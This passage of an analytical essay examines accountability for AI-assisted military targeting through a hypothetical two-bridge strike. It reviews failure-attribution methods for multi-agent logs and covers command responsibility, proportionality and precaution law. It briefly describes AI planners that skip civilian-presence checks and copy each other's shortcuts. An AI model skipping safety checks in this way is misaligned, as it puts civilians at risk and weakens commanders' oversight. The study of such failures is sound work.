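Researchers have since improved on these scores. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, argue that earlier methods treat a log as a flat sequence of text, although the events in it depend on each other in more complicated ways. Their method, CHIEF, uses a language model to divide the log into subtasks and draw a graph of which agents and steps passed information to which others. The model then describes what a correct result for each subtask should have looked like. CHIEF works backwards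 through the subtasks whose results fell short and checks whether each error began at that step or came from an earlier one.

The table shows the percentage of failures for which each method found the right agent and the right step, as Wang and colleagues report them. The long logs come from one carefully built system and the short logs from 126 automatically generated ones. FAMAS, an earlier method, runs the same task many times and compares the runs statistically.

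| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once | 50.0 | 5.2 | 61.1 | 13.5 |
| FAMAS | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| CHIEF | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |
| CHIEF, without the correct answer | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |

The last row is the most relevant to war. In the other tests, the method was given the correct answer to the question the agents had failed to answer, but a military plan has no answer key. Without the answer, CHIEF still found the right agent in about seven cases out of ten. That is accurate enough to tell an engineer where to look first, but not to justify ending someone's career, especially as the method picked the wrong step in most of the long logs. Newer models may well do better.

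Zhang and colleagues also simplify their benchmark by counting only the earliest decisive error when a failure has several. In the two-bridge plan, this rule would probably select the route planner's closure of the north bridge, because it came before the strike plan and the merge. But the closure was not an error by any standard the route planner had, and coming first does not make it worse than what followed. Wang and colleagues use the same rule, and say they have not yet verified whether CHIEF works when a failure builds up from many small deviations.

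Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, drop the assumption that a failure has one root cause. In a collection of failures where people have already labelled every error, they look for pairs in which one type of error tends to come before another and makes it more likely. They test some of these links by repairing the first error and checking whether the second disappears. A language model then uses the graph of these links to look for errors it missed on a first reading. On one set of logs, the graph roughly doubled GPT-oss-120B's score for finding both the type and the place of errors, but only from 4.6 to 9.5 out of 100. A military staff would also need many labelled failures to build such a graph, and there will hopefully be few disproportionate attacks to include.

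People do not always agree on the right answer either. For another benchmark, described in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators read failure logs independently before discussing them. Their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this disagreement as information about the failure rather than noise to remove. This seems right for the two-bridge plan. One expert might name the merge and another the missing rule, and forcing them to agree would hide a choice about who should have prevented the deaths.

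### Running the plan again

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that nobody can tell from a finished log whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They say the investigator should instead restore the system to a moment before the failure, change only the suspected part of the history, and let the agents continue. For the two-bridge plan, this would mean restoring the software just before the merge and running it once with the closure in its history and once without.

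A system restored from a saved copy may not behave as the original did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points, restarted it from each saved copy, and compared the result with the original run. Some of the environment's tools failed at random. When the failure rate was 5 percent, the restored run departed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and at 20 percent it did so in 20. The restored copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have trusted them. The saved files lacked the current position in the random number sequence, and the differences vanished once the researchers saved that too. The final task results were the same in every run. A fixed program made the choices, so the experiment does not show how much a language model's behaviour would change.

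When exact repetition is impossible, an investigator can run the same step many times and look at the range of results. Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this and uses the Shapley value for steps that interact, though Shah has validated it only on synthetic cases. The method could help after a bad merge. Suppose the orchestrator requested a new civilian estimate in 40 of 100 reruns. Its failure to request one in the original run would then be partly bad luck, although someone still chose to field software that made the request only some of the time. If it never requested one in the reruns, the fault would lie in the design, and the investigator should talk to the integrator.

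A rerun needs the original model, data and settings. The language model behind an agent can change, as it was due to in Maven after the order to stop using Claude, and the force may not have kept the old one. A rerun can show what the software would have offered if it had used a new estimate, but only testimony and inference can indicate whether the commander would then have refused the strike at 05:30 that morning.

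### How agents change each other's behaviour

Testing each planner separately before an operation will not always show how the group behaves, because a planner's behavior can depend on what it has seen others do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Jiayuan Liu and colleagues had language models play repeated games where each player can gain by exploiting the others. One model cooperated only 6.9 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced rounds in its record of the game with invented rounds of cooperation, the figure rose to 97.4 percent.

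When planners influence each other, it is harder to attribute a failure to one of them. Suppose a planner skips a slow check on civilian presence, the orchestrator accepts its figure, and a second planner sees this and skips its own check. If the second planner's figure leads to deaths, an investigator who examines only that planner will find a fault that did not appear when engineers tested it alone. A causal model of the failure would need a variable for the first planner's shortcut and another for the decision to let planners see each other's work.

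The size of the effect will not carry over directly to military planning, since even in these games it was smaller for weaker models. How much the agents can see of each other also matters. In a design with a central orchestrator, a planner that receives only its own task may never see another planner's shortcut, whereas planners that share a live map or database could. In either design, testing each planner separately does not test the combined system that the force will use.

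Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe other experiments that bear on hand-offs. Jin and colleagues had coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9 percent when the researchers reset the software to a correct state before each bug, but only 36.5 percent when the agents had to build on earlier repairs. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues showed models the same wrong claim and changed only its apparent source. The models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct the claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it seemed to be their own earlier thought. These tests used code, mathematics and logic, but every merge also builds on earlier work and involves labels showing where that work came from. An orchestrator that rewrites a planner's estimate in its own words may become less likely to question it.

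### Traceability and accountability

Even if these methods worked perfectly and gave the investigator a complete provenance record of the two-bridge plan and a correct causal analysis, Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that this would not amount to accountability. Traceability is the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, whereas accountability is a moral and legal condition in which a human being must answer for the consequences. Filler thinks AI can improve traceability, because software can record the information it processed and the options it rejected more objectively than a tired officer remembers them. But he writes that "an audit trail does not absolve a commander of responsibility", and he sees the trail as evidence for holding the commander to account.

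*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on public administration research that divides accountability into three phases. Someone gives an account of their conduct to a person entitled to hear it, the two debate it, and the listener reaches a judgment and may impose a sanction. A provenance record is useful in the first phase because it can show that the estimator predicted 2 civilians at 04:00 and that nobody asked for a new figure after the closure. In the debate, however, a person has to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a two-hour-old figure, and a log doesn't contain that justification unless somebody thought about the question at the time.

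Filler divides responsibility by role. Developers answer for foreseeable limits in the design, operators for using the system properly in context, commanders for authorizing its use, and states for the laws and institutions around it. He believes any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology itself. The two-bridge plan mostly supports his claim, because someone could have required a new estimate after a road closure. The claim is less convincing when interactions between agents produce behaviour that no reasonable test would have revealed. Filler would probably reply that a commander should not use a system whose behaviour nobody can predict well enough, which moves responsibility back to the decision to field it.

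He says that commanders who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. The commander of the two-bridge plan might meet this standard for the estimator, the route planner and the fires planner, each of which had performed well in tests, but still not know how often their results go wrong when the orchestrator combines them.

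## When a commander is criminally liable for what others did

Fielding a group of AI planners without knowing how often their combined results go wrong could end a commander's career, but a criminal conviction requires much more. The closest criminal doctrine is command responsibility, which can make superiors liable for subordinates' crimes they never ordered. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, writes that some lawyers treat the doctrine as a "panacea" for the worry that nobody will be held accountable for what autonomous weapons do. It looks equally promising for plans made by AI, since it covers people who were in charge but did not do the harm themselves.

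### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines during the last eleven months of the Second World War. In that time, his troops massacred civilians in Manila and killed prisoners of war. After he surrendered, the United States tried him before a commission of five army officers. The charge, quoted in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, was that he had failed to control his troops, "permitting them to commit" the atrocities. He answered that his communications and chain of command had broken down and that he would have punished the crimes if he had known about them. According to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*, the commission sentenced him to death on 7 December 1945, and he was hanged the following February.

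The US Supreme Court had let the sentence stand. The majority found that the charge described a violation of the law of war, but it declined to "appraise the evidence" or consider what Yamashita had done to prevent the crimes, in a passage reproduced in Citizendium's *In re Yamashita*. A dissenting justice objected that "Not even knowledge of these crimes was attributed to him", in an opinion reprinted by the Future of Freedom Foundation. Many lawyers have since read the case as a conviction for holding a position, and later law added conditions to prevent such convictions. But even Yamashita's prosecutors could point to soldiers who had murdered people, which a prosecutor in the two-bridge case may be unable to do.

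The doctrine entered treaty law in 1977 through Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under article 86, superiors do not escape responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they failed to do everything feasible to stop it when they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent and report breaches by their troops and by "other persons under their control". Spadaro points out that the Protocol creates duties for states, whereas the statutes of international courts define when an individual is criminally responsible.

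The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked out many of the doctrine's details in its 1998 and 2001 judgments on Čelebići, a Bosnian camp where guards murdered and tortured Serb prisoners. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), gave the doctrine its current form. Prosecutors must show that subordinates under the commander's effective control committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that the commander did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures", as quoted in *Prosecutor v. Bemba*. The United States has joined neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute, though most of its NATO allies have joined both.

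### Who counts as a subordinate

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that formal rank creates only a presumption of effective control, which the defence can rebut. A person can have effective control without an official post, and even great influence does not necessarily amount to it. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the ICC's trial judges looked for signs such as the power to give orders that subordinates obey, discipline or replace them, start investigations, and send forces into battle and withdraw them.

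The commander of the two-bridge plan clearly has this power over the headquarters staff, including the officer who typed in the mission and the officer who sent the firing order to the artillery. A court would probably not consider the commander's influence over the integrator to be effective control. If the commander distrusts the software, they can stop using it, report the fault and press the contracting office for a correction, but they cannot discipline the engineer who left out the rule on stale estimates or stop the company from releasing a new version.

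A contractor's engineer who works inside the headquarters and takes daily instructions from the operations officer is a harder case. The phrase "other persons under their control" could cover the engineer. A court would ask what the commander could actually do about the engineer's conduct, such as forbidding a change to the software or sending the engineer home and reporting them to the authorities.

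The integrator's managers are superiors because they control their own engineers. Article 28 also covers civilian superiors, but prosecutors must prove that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A manager, like a commander, is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime.

### Whether anyone committed a crime

In the two-bridge plan, the route planner, the fires planner and the orchestrator contributed most to the deaths, and all three are software. The ICC can try only human beings. Spadaro adds that a machine cannot have the guilty state of mind that a crime requires.

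The people who contributed do not fill the gap. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and the ICC's appeal judges have interpreted this to mean being virtually certain that the consequence will follow. The officer who entered the mission expected a strike on enemy vehicles. The officer who sent the firing order had read that 2 civilians were at risk. The engineer had never heard of the town. Perhaps all of them were careless, but several people's carelessness does not add up to one person's intent. If none of them committed a crime, the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent or punish one. (The commander may still be liable for personally approving the attack, which is a separate basis for prosecution.)

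The doctrine would apply if the facts changed slightly. Suppose that at 05:50 the officer responsible for the firing order sees sixty civilians on a drone's video feed and sends the order anyway. That officer has committed a crime by knowingly launching an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive, and a commander who was watching the same feed and let the strike go ahead is liable too. A commander who was asleep may not be liable for the strike itself. But if they learn at 07:00 what the officer saw, they must act, because the ICC's trial judges treated preventing a crime, repressing it and referring it to the authorities as separate duties. A commander who learns of the crime and does nothing could be prosecuted for that failure alone.

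### Reason to know and "should have known"

Courts disagree about how much a superior has to find out. The Čelebići appeal judges held that superiors "had reason to know" of crimes only if information that would have put them on notice was available to them, whether or not they had read it. The Rome Statute uses "should have known" instead. The ICC judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba thought this wording went further and obliged commanders to seek out information about what their troops were doing. The trial judges did not settle the matter, so the stricter reading has less authority than one might expect.

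The integrator in the two-bridge example had found stale estimates in 30 percent of its test merges. Whether a superior meets the standard can depend on where the report of those tests was.

| Standard | Who it applies to | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Had reason to know | Superiors before the Yugoslavia tribunal | The report reached the commander's headquarters, and the commander never opened it |
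| Should have known | Military commanders before the ICC | Nobody sent the report, but a reasonable commander would have asked for it |
| Consciously disregarded clear information | Civilian superiors before the ICC | A manager at the integrator read the report and chose to ignore it |

The report contains an error rate, but all three rows assume that it is evidence of a crime. Suppose the 30 percent rate holds when the force uses the software, and one stale estimate in fifty conceals a disproportionate attack. Then 0.6 percent of merged plans are disproportionate. A headquarters that approves 500 merged plans has about a 95 percent chance of launching at least one disproportionate attack, even though each plan is very probably proportionate.

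Superiors do not need to know the details of a crime or who will commit it, but the error rate on its own does not show that a subordinate is about to commit a war crime. The commander who reads the report learns that somebody on the staff will sooner or later launch a disproportionate attack while honestly believing a wrong number. That person will not be committing a crime of intent, so the error rate gives the commander reason to expect accidents. Ignoring the report might well justify dismissal or support a charge of dereliction of duty under national military law.

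Spadaro argues that the first time an autonomous weapon malfunctions, its operator may lack the state of mind for a war crime, in which case the operator's superior is not liable either. After that, both are on notice of the fault. If the operator uses the weapon again with the required state of mind, the superior is liable for failing to prevent it, and may have to withdraw the weapon until the fault is corrected. The same reasoning would apply to a staff that has seen a road closure crowd a bridge and keeps sending firing orders based on old estimates.

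In his Lieber Institute article, Jenks continues his example of the crewed and uncrewed systems that each mistake a school for a command post. The commander learns of both errors but sends both systems out again, and they continue to hit the wrong buildings. Jenks says commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that using either system would violate the law, and they could have stepped in. This follows the doctrine closely for the crewed system, as long as the crew's own conduct is criminal. But there is no subordinate in the case of the AI system, so a prosecutor would more naturally charge the commander with launching the second attack.

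Jenks also doubts that this is fair to commanders. Other people decided how much risk the system would take before the commander received it. Some of its unpredictability may be deliberate, because an enemy can exploit a force that behaves predictably. He therefore raises the idea of holding testers and evaluators criminally liable if they should have known that a system might misidentify a school and could have limited that risk. This would cover some people whom command responsibility misses, but it would need a new offence or a broad reading of an existing one.

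Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders cannot plead that they did not understand the technology. They have to learn its limits, install available corrections, take note of published defect reports, and examine the software's output before acting on it. A commander who does all this is not liable for a wrong conclusion that was reasonable at the time. A court also cannot infer knowledge from a warning that was unintelligible or buried in more data than anyone could read. For example, a commander who received forty pages of output with the bridge closure on page 31 could fairly argue that they did not know about it.

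### What the commander failed to do

Bemba's case is the only one in which the ICC's appeal judges have examined in detail what a commander did about his troops' crimes. Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese armed movement, and in October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president. Over the next four and a half months they murdered, raped and looted. The trial judges convicted him in 2016. In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because the majority thought the trial judges had misjudged his response to the crimes.

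Bemba had set up inquiries, given a speech to his troops, held a court-martial, and written to the United Nations representative in the country. The trial judges considered these measures inadequate and thought he mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. On appeal, the ICC (2018) found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, whose investigators depended partly on the local authorities. It also found that they had given his motives too much weight, since a measure that protects an army's reputation can still prevent crimes.

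The majority's general statements about measures matter more for AI planners than the facts of the case do. Commanders do not have to take every possible measure. They may weigh a measure's drawbacks against its benefits, and choose the one that least disrupts their operations if they can reasonably expect it to work. Judges must avoid hindsight and identify what the commander should have done "in concreto" (in the particular circumstances), rather than just list what the commander could have tried.

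For the two-bridge plan, this rules out a general complaint that the commander should have supervised the AI more closely. A prosecutor would have to name a specific measure, such as a standing order that nobody fires near a road closed since the last civilian estimate until a new one arrives. If a new estimate takes five minutes, it is hard to justify going without one. If it takes three hours and the enemy vehicles will have gone by then, the commander has a better defence, though the reasonable choice might still have been not to strike on old figures at all.

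A commander may depend on a vendor much as Bemba depended on the Central African authorities. A commander who cannot change the orchestrator's code is not at fault for leaving it unchanged, but can still order the staff to check merges by hand. Under the same judgment, a commander who asks an independent team to investigate the software is responsible for the team missing the fault only if the inquiry's shortcomings were serious and the commander knew about them and had both the practical means and the authority to correct them.

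Two of the five judges would have upheld the conviction. One contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* says the majority set the bar "quite low", given that the statute refers to "all" necessary measures. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that commanders could use distance to shirk their duties. Similarly, if technical distance from AI planners counted in a commander's favour, a force would have less reason to give its commanders the access and training that would remove the excuse.

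The majority also compared Bemba with a reasonably diligent commander in comparable circumstances. It is unclear who that commander would be when AI does the planning. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, published an article in 2026 about a commander who receives an AI-derived target at 02:47 and has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. An allied force supplied the model, and an allied intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, spent sixteen hours building a picture of the target's movements. The commander's own legal officer has thirty seconds to give advice. The strike goes well, but the commander has to invent a procedure on the spot because no published Australian doctrine sets a standard for such decisions.

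The paper proposes procedures that units could try in the meantime, and bases the commander's accountability on articles 86 and 87. These provisions fit the scenario less well than the paper suggests, because the allied analysts are not the commander's subordinates and the commander personally authorises the strike. Any prosecution would therefore probably concern the commander's own decision. The paper seems to use "command responsibility" to mean the general military duty of command. But the lack of doctrine it criticises still matters in criminal law, because without an accepted practice, judges and lawyers will have to argue afterwards about what a diligent commander would have done in those ninety seconds.

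Article 28 also requires that the crimes happened "as a result" of the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Some judges in Bemba's case wanted at least a high probability that the crimes would not have happened if he had done his duty, while others thought no causal link was necessary. In the two-bridge case this disagreement would hardly matter, because the standing order would have stopped the attack.

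### Treating the software as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias propose treating the machine as the missing subordinate. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, programs that choose and attack targets in computer networks. They argue that soldiers also make their own decisions, but within limits that commanders set through orders, training and supervision. Commanders set a program's limits by technical means. They can direct the program, restrict its targets, monitor it and withdraw it, so many signs of effective control are present. Control may be missing if the program works too fast to supervise or in a network that the commander cannot reach. Their example is Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges in an Iranian plant whose computers had no connection to the internet.

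They deal with the guilty state of mind mainly by arguing that command responsibility does not require the subordinate to have one. On this view, a subordinate's "crime" only has to be a prohibited act. If a soldier kills civilians but has an excuse, such as mental impairment, the soldier's superior can still be liable for not preventing the killing. Commanders also have to step in before anyone has established the culprit's intent. On punishment, the ICC's trial judges defined "repress" to include restraining and holding back. A commander can do this to a program by having it corrected or by taking it out of use.

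Spadaro disagrees on nearly every point. She argues that commanders direct, restrict and withdraw all their weapons, yet nobody proposes treating other weapons as subordinates. An excuse applies to a person who could normally be guilty, and a machine can never be guilty. A commander can correct a program but cannot discipline it or refer it to a prosecutor. Because effective control partly consists of being able to do those things, she concludes that no commander can have the effective control over a machine that the doctrine requires. She also worries about fairness, because a commander could become a war criminal over an event that no human intended and that the commander could not predict.

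Much of this dispute depends on what a convicted commander is guilty of. Buchan and Tsagourias think it is neglect of the commander's own duty, a view they take from the Yugoslavia tribunal. If so, it may matter little whether the neglect allowed a soldier or a program to do the harm, and a court can adjust the sentence to the neglect. Spadaro follows the view that commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes, which she says most judges and scholars hold. That view requires an actual crime. The wording of article 28 supports her, since it makes commanders responsible for crimes committed by forces under their control. Buchan and Tsagourias's proposal is better understood as a reform, and Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, likewise speak of adapting command responsibility to AI.

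Even as a reform, it would not help much with the two-bridge plan. Buchan and Tsagourias illustrate a prohibited act with a program that directly attacks a civilian network, which is wrong whatever anyone expected. But whether an attack is disproportionate depends on the civilian harm the attacker *expects*, so a court that leaves out expectations has nothing to compare with the military advantage. It could ask what a reasonable planner would have expected, but the estimator had no information about the closure and the route planner had none about the strike. The orchestrator had both facts, but it attacked nothing and only produced an option that a person chose.

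The proposal also does not cover the integrator. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a programmer outside the chain of command could occasionally share control of a weapon with the commander and be liable as a commander. They exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who approve a weapon for use, because none of them controls it in the relevant way. The engineer who never wrote the rule on stale estimates would almost certainly be excluded too.

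Where existing law does apply to a new commander, a further difficulty may arise because a faulty orchestrator can stay in the headquarters for years while officers change posts. International courts have held that commanders are not liable for failing to punish crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias would extend this duty to punish to successors who learn that a system has caused unlawful harm. Under either rule, a successor who knows about the fault and keeps using the software risks liability for any later harm, if the other elements of liability are present.

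### How people assign blame in a hierarchy

*Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) compares the legal proposal with psychological research, beginning with evidence in its favour. People readily treat machines as members of a group. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, gave their bomb-disposal robots names and promotions. Kneer and Christen presented people in Japan, Germany and the United States with Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. The Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether the pilot was human or artificial, while the Germans and Americans blamed the commander more when the pilot was artificial.

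But the commander who sent the artificial pilot received less blame than the human pilot did in the other version of the story. Oimann and Salatino conclude that some of the responsibility never passes to the commander. The philosophers Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reply that the blame a human pilot would have deserved is the wrong standard for a case with no human pilot. This seems right, at least for criminal law, where a court decides whether a particular person meets the conditions for guilt rather than dividing up a fixed amount of blame.

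Other experiments tested how responsible commanders feel. In 2018 Caspar and colleagues had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent and a victim, with the commander telling the agent to give the victim painful electric shocks. They measured the participants' sense of agency, the feeling that an action is one's own, by asking how much time had passed between the action and its result, because people tend to perceive a shorter interval when they feel that they caused the result. The sense of agency was lower in agents who followed orders than in agents who chose freely, and lower in commanders who had someone else give the shock than in commanders who gave it themselves.

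In a later brain-scan study by the same group, published in 2021, participants who freely chose what to order showed less activity in areas linked to empathy than participants who freely chose what to do themselves. Yet commanders rated their own responsibility higher when they gave the order to a robot than when they gave it to a person.

These results transfer only partly to AI planners. In the shock experiments, the commander decided on the harm and the subordinate carried it out, whereas planning software usually proposes the attack and the commander approves it. This might weaken the commander's sense of agency further, or strengthen it, since approval is a deliberate act. We cannot tell which from these experiments.

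Oimann and Salatino do not think that such findings should decide who is liable. Many commanders may feel little responsibility for what their soldiers do, but the law holds them responsible anyway so that they will supervise properly. Oimann and Salatino worry that superiors could use a machine with the status of a subordinate as a scapegoat, and might then prefer machines for the tasks most likely to go wrong. The commander of the two-bridge plan could truthfully say that the orchestrator never requested a new estimate. A human chief of staff accused of the same failure could at least reply that nobody had told them to request one.

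## When drafting, merging or approving a plan is itself a crime

A prosecutor who cannot use command responsibility in the two-bridge case can still charge people for what they did themselves. Someone told the software what to plan, someone connected the planners, someone sent the firing order, and the commander approved the attack. Any of these acts can be a war crime, but only if the person who did it knew enough about the harm the attack would cause.

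### Who plans and who decides

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977) puts the duties of precaution and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Once it becomes apparent that an attack would break these rules, the attacker must cancel or suspend it. Customary law also requires states outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel, to take precautions. But the exact scope of the customary rule is disputed, as an Israeli military lawyer noted at a round table of the IIHL (2021), a humanitarian-law institute in Sanremo.

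Software cannot owe a duty under a treaty, so "those who plan" must still mean people when AI planners draft the plan. The article does not mention rank or say that planners must have written the plan personally. The officer who enters the mission and the targeting officer who adopts the strike schedule both plan an attack in the ordinary sense of the words, and the commander who approves the schedule decides on one. The phrase fits the integrator's engineer less well, because the engineer set rules for combining plans months earlier and was not planning to attack anything.

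Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writes that a chain of decision-making has as many levels of liability as it has links. Intelligence services are liable for unreliable information. Planners and decision-makers need not have first-hand knowledge of the target, but they are liable if they have reliable intelligence and still choose wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. People staff every link in this chain, but in the two-bridge plan no person performs the merge, so the duty to assess the combined attack falls on whoever adopts the result.

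The duties also begin before an attack. Closing the north bridge was not an attack, so most of article 57 did not apply to it. But the article's first paragraph requires "constant care" for civilians in all military operations, and Quéguiner reads this as a binding duty in its own right that covers troop movements. On his reading, the staff owed the evacuating civilians care when it sent a supply column across their bridge. He also holds that an attacker must update its information about the target if time has passed since planning. He is writing about whether the target is still military, but the same reasoning seems to apply to the number of civilians there.

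In a case Quéguiner discusses, which is almost the reverse of the two-bridge plan, an army destroys every bridge over a river to stop an enemy advance. A pilot may think the strike on one bridge is disproportionate, but the operation as a whole may still be proportionate, because only the loss of all the bridges stops the enemy. Quéguiner disagrees with lawyers who conclude from this that pilots can leave proportionality to the people who give the orders. In Quéguiner's view, a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least hold fire until they have left, or ask for confirmation of the order. In the two-bridge plan, each part looks acceptable but the whole is not, so the planners must assess the whole plan, and the gun crew or drone operator must stop if they see the crowd.

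Quéguiner presents these duties as binding. A state that breaches them is responsible under international law, but the breach is not automatically a crime. Under article 85 of the Protocol, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launches it wilfully, knows that it will cause excessive harm, and causes death or serious injury.

### Planning, ordering and drafting

The statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) allowed it to punish people who planned or ordered a crime as well as those who carried it out. Its trial judges sentenced Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, to 25 years in prison, partly for his role in ordering an attack on the village of Ahmići in which more than 100 Muslim civilians died. The appeal judges in his case held that planning requires one or more people to design criminal conduct that someone later carries out, and that the design must contribute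 substantially to that conduct (ICTY, 2004). Ordering requires a person in a position of authority to instruct someone else to commit an offence, but the two need not have a formal superior-subordinate relationship.

For both planning and ordering, the accused need only have been aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone would commit a crime in carrying out the plan or order. This is easier to prove than the virtual certainty that the ICC demands, but it still excludes small risks. In an earlier appeal, the judges rejected the idea that knowing of any risk, however low, could make someone guilty of ordering a crime, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić*. Suppose again that 0.6 percent of merged plans are disproportionate. A commander who knows only that figure is not aware of a substantial likelihood. But the commander may also know that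 the staff has just closed the bridge next to the target and that the civilian estimate predates the closure, in which case the known risk in this particular plan is much higher.

The Rome Statute lists ordering a war crime as a form of liability, but not planning one. To be liable at the ICC, a planner would have to be an accomplice or a joint perpetrator.

Two American trials at Nuremberg dealt with people who drafted orders without commanding anyone. In the Hostage case, which concerned killings by German forces in southeastern Europe, the judges acquitted two chiefs of staff, Hermann Foertsch and Kurt von Geitner, partly because neither had any command authority. In the High Command case, defence lawyers cited those acquittals to argue that only the commanding general is responsible for crimes within a command. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial*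 (1949) reprints the judges' answer. They accepted the law in the Hostage case but treated the acquittals as a finding on those particular facts. They held that if the basic idea behind an order is criminal, a staff officer who puts it into the form of a military order, or makes sure that it reaches the units, commits a crime. The accused had boasted of softening some orders for humane reasons, and the judges replied that officers with that much freedom were "not mere transcribers". A chief of staff who takes no part in a crime is not guilty of failing to stop it, because a chief of staff can only tell the commander.

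Citizendium's *High Command Case (NMT)* lists life imprisonment for one of these drafters, Walter Warlimont, deputy chief of the armed forces' operations staff, and seven years for another, Rudolf Lehmann, head of the armed forces' legal department.

Lacking command therefore does not protect a staff officer who uses AI planners, and letting software write the wording probably does not either. But Warlimont and Lehmann helped draft orders whose purpose was criminal, such as orders to kill prisoners, whereas the two-bridge plan was meant to destroy enemy vehicles. The same judges held that field commanders may presume, unless they know otherwise, that someone has checked the legality of the orders they receive, and that an error of judgment on a disputable legal point is not a crime.

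The passage on the Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order comes closer to the two-bridge case. The order took away the courts' power to try civilians in occupied Soviet territory and let officers deal with them summarily. The judges convicted commanders who passed on an order that "could, and from its terms would, be illegally applied" without adding proper safeguards. An integrator that releases a planning tool without a rule on stale estimates has also passed on something dangerous without a safeguard. But the comparison fails on the word "would", because the order's terms invited illegal killings, while the software produced them only when several things coincided.

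### Knowing that an attack is excessive

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the general requirement of intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. For disproportionate attacks, article 8 requires the attacker to know that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage anticipated. The Protocol's proportionality rule only requires the harm to be "excessive", so a close case can breach the Protocol without being a crime at the ICC. If the estimate for the south bridge had been 12 civilians, and experienced officers disagreed about whether that was too many, a prosecutor would probably fail to convict even a commander who knew the number.

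Under the ICC's Elements of Crimes, the official guide to its offences, the accused must also have personally judged the harm to be excessive, based on the information available at the time. The commander in the two-bridge case had a figure of 2 and judged it acceptable. The orchestrator held both of the facts that made the figure wrong, but that does not affect this test, because no rule attributes a program's information to the person who reads its output.

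A prosecutor cannot prove knowledge by adding up the risks of a whole campaign. A headquarters that approves enough merged plans will almost certainly launch a disproportionate attack eventually, but the offence requires launching a particular attack knowing that it will be excessive. If each plan has a 0.6 percent chance of being disproportionate, the commander could truthfully say that each was 99.4 percent likely to be proportionate.

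Outside the ICC, lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, whereas a negligent one should have seen it but did not. The judges who tried Stanislav Galić, the general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, held in 2003 that "wilfully" in article 85 covers recklessness but not negligence. The ruling concerned attacks directed at civilians. For disproportionate attacks, article 85 also requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive, which is hard to reconcile with recklessness because a reckless person need only be aware of a risk.

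The disagreement could decide a case. Suppose the commander notices that the estimate dates from 04:00 and the closure from 05:00, wonders whether the evacuees have moved to the south bridge, and approves the strike without asking. This commander is reckless and may have been aware of a substantial likelihood of a crime. At the ICC, the defence would argue that wondering whether the evacuees had moved does not amount to knowledge, and would probably win.

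Marta Bo, a researcher on international criminal law, writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that the war crimes that cover attacks now require direct intent. She expects that courts will increasingly have to ask whether people could foresee and understand the risks of the systems they used. She also expects more cases about omissions, because if people mostly supervise software, their wrongdoing will mostly consist of failing to supervise it.

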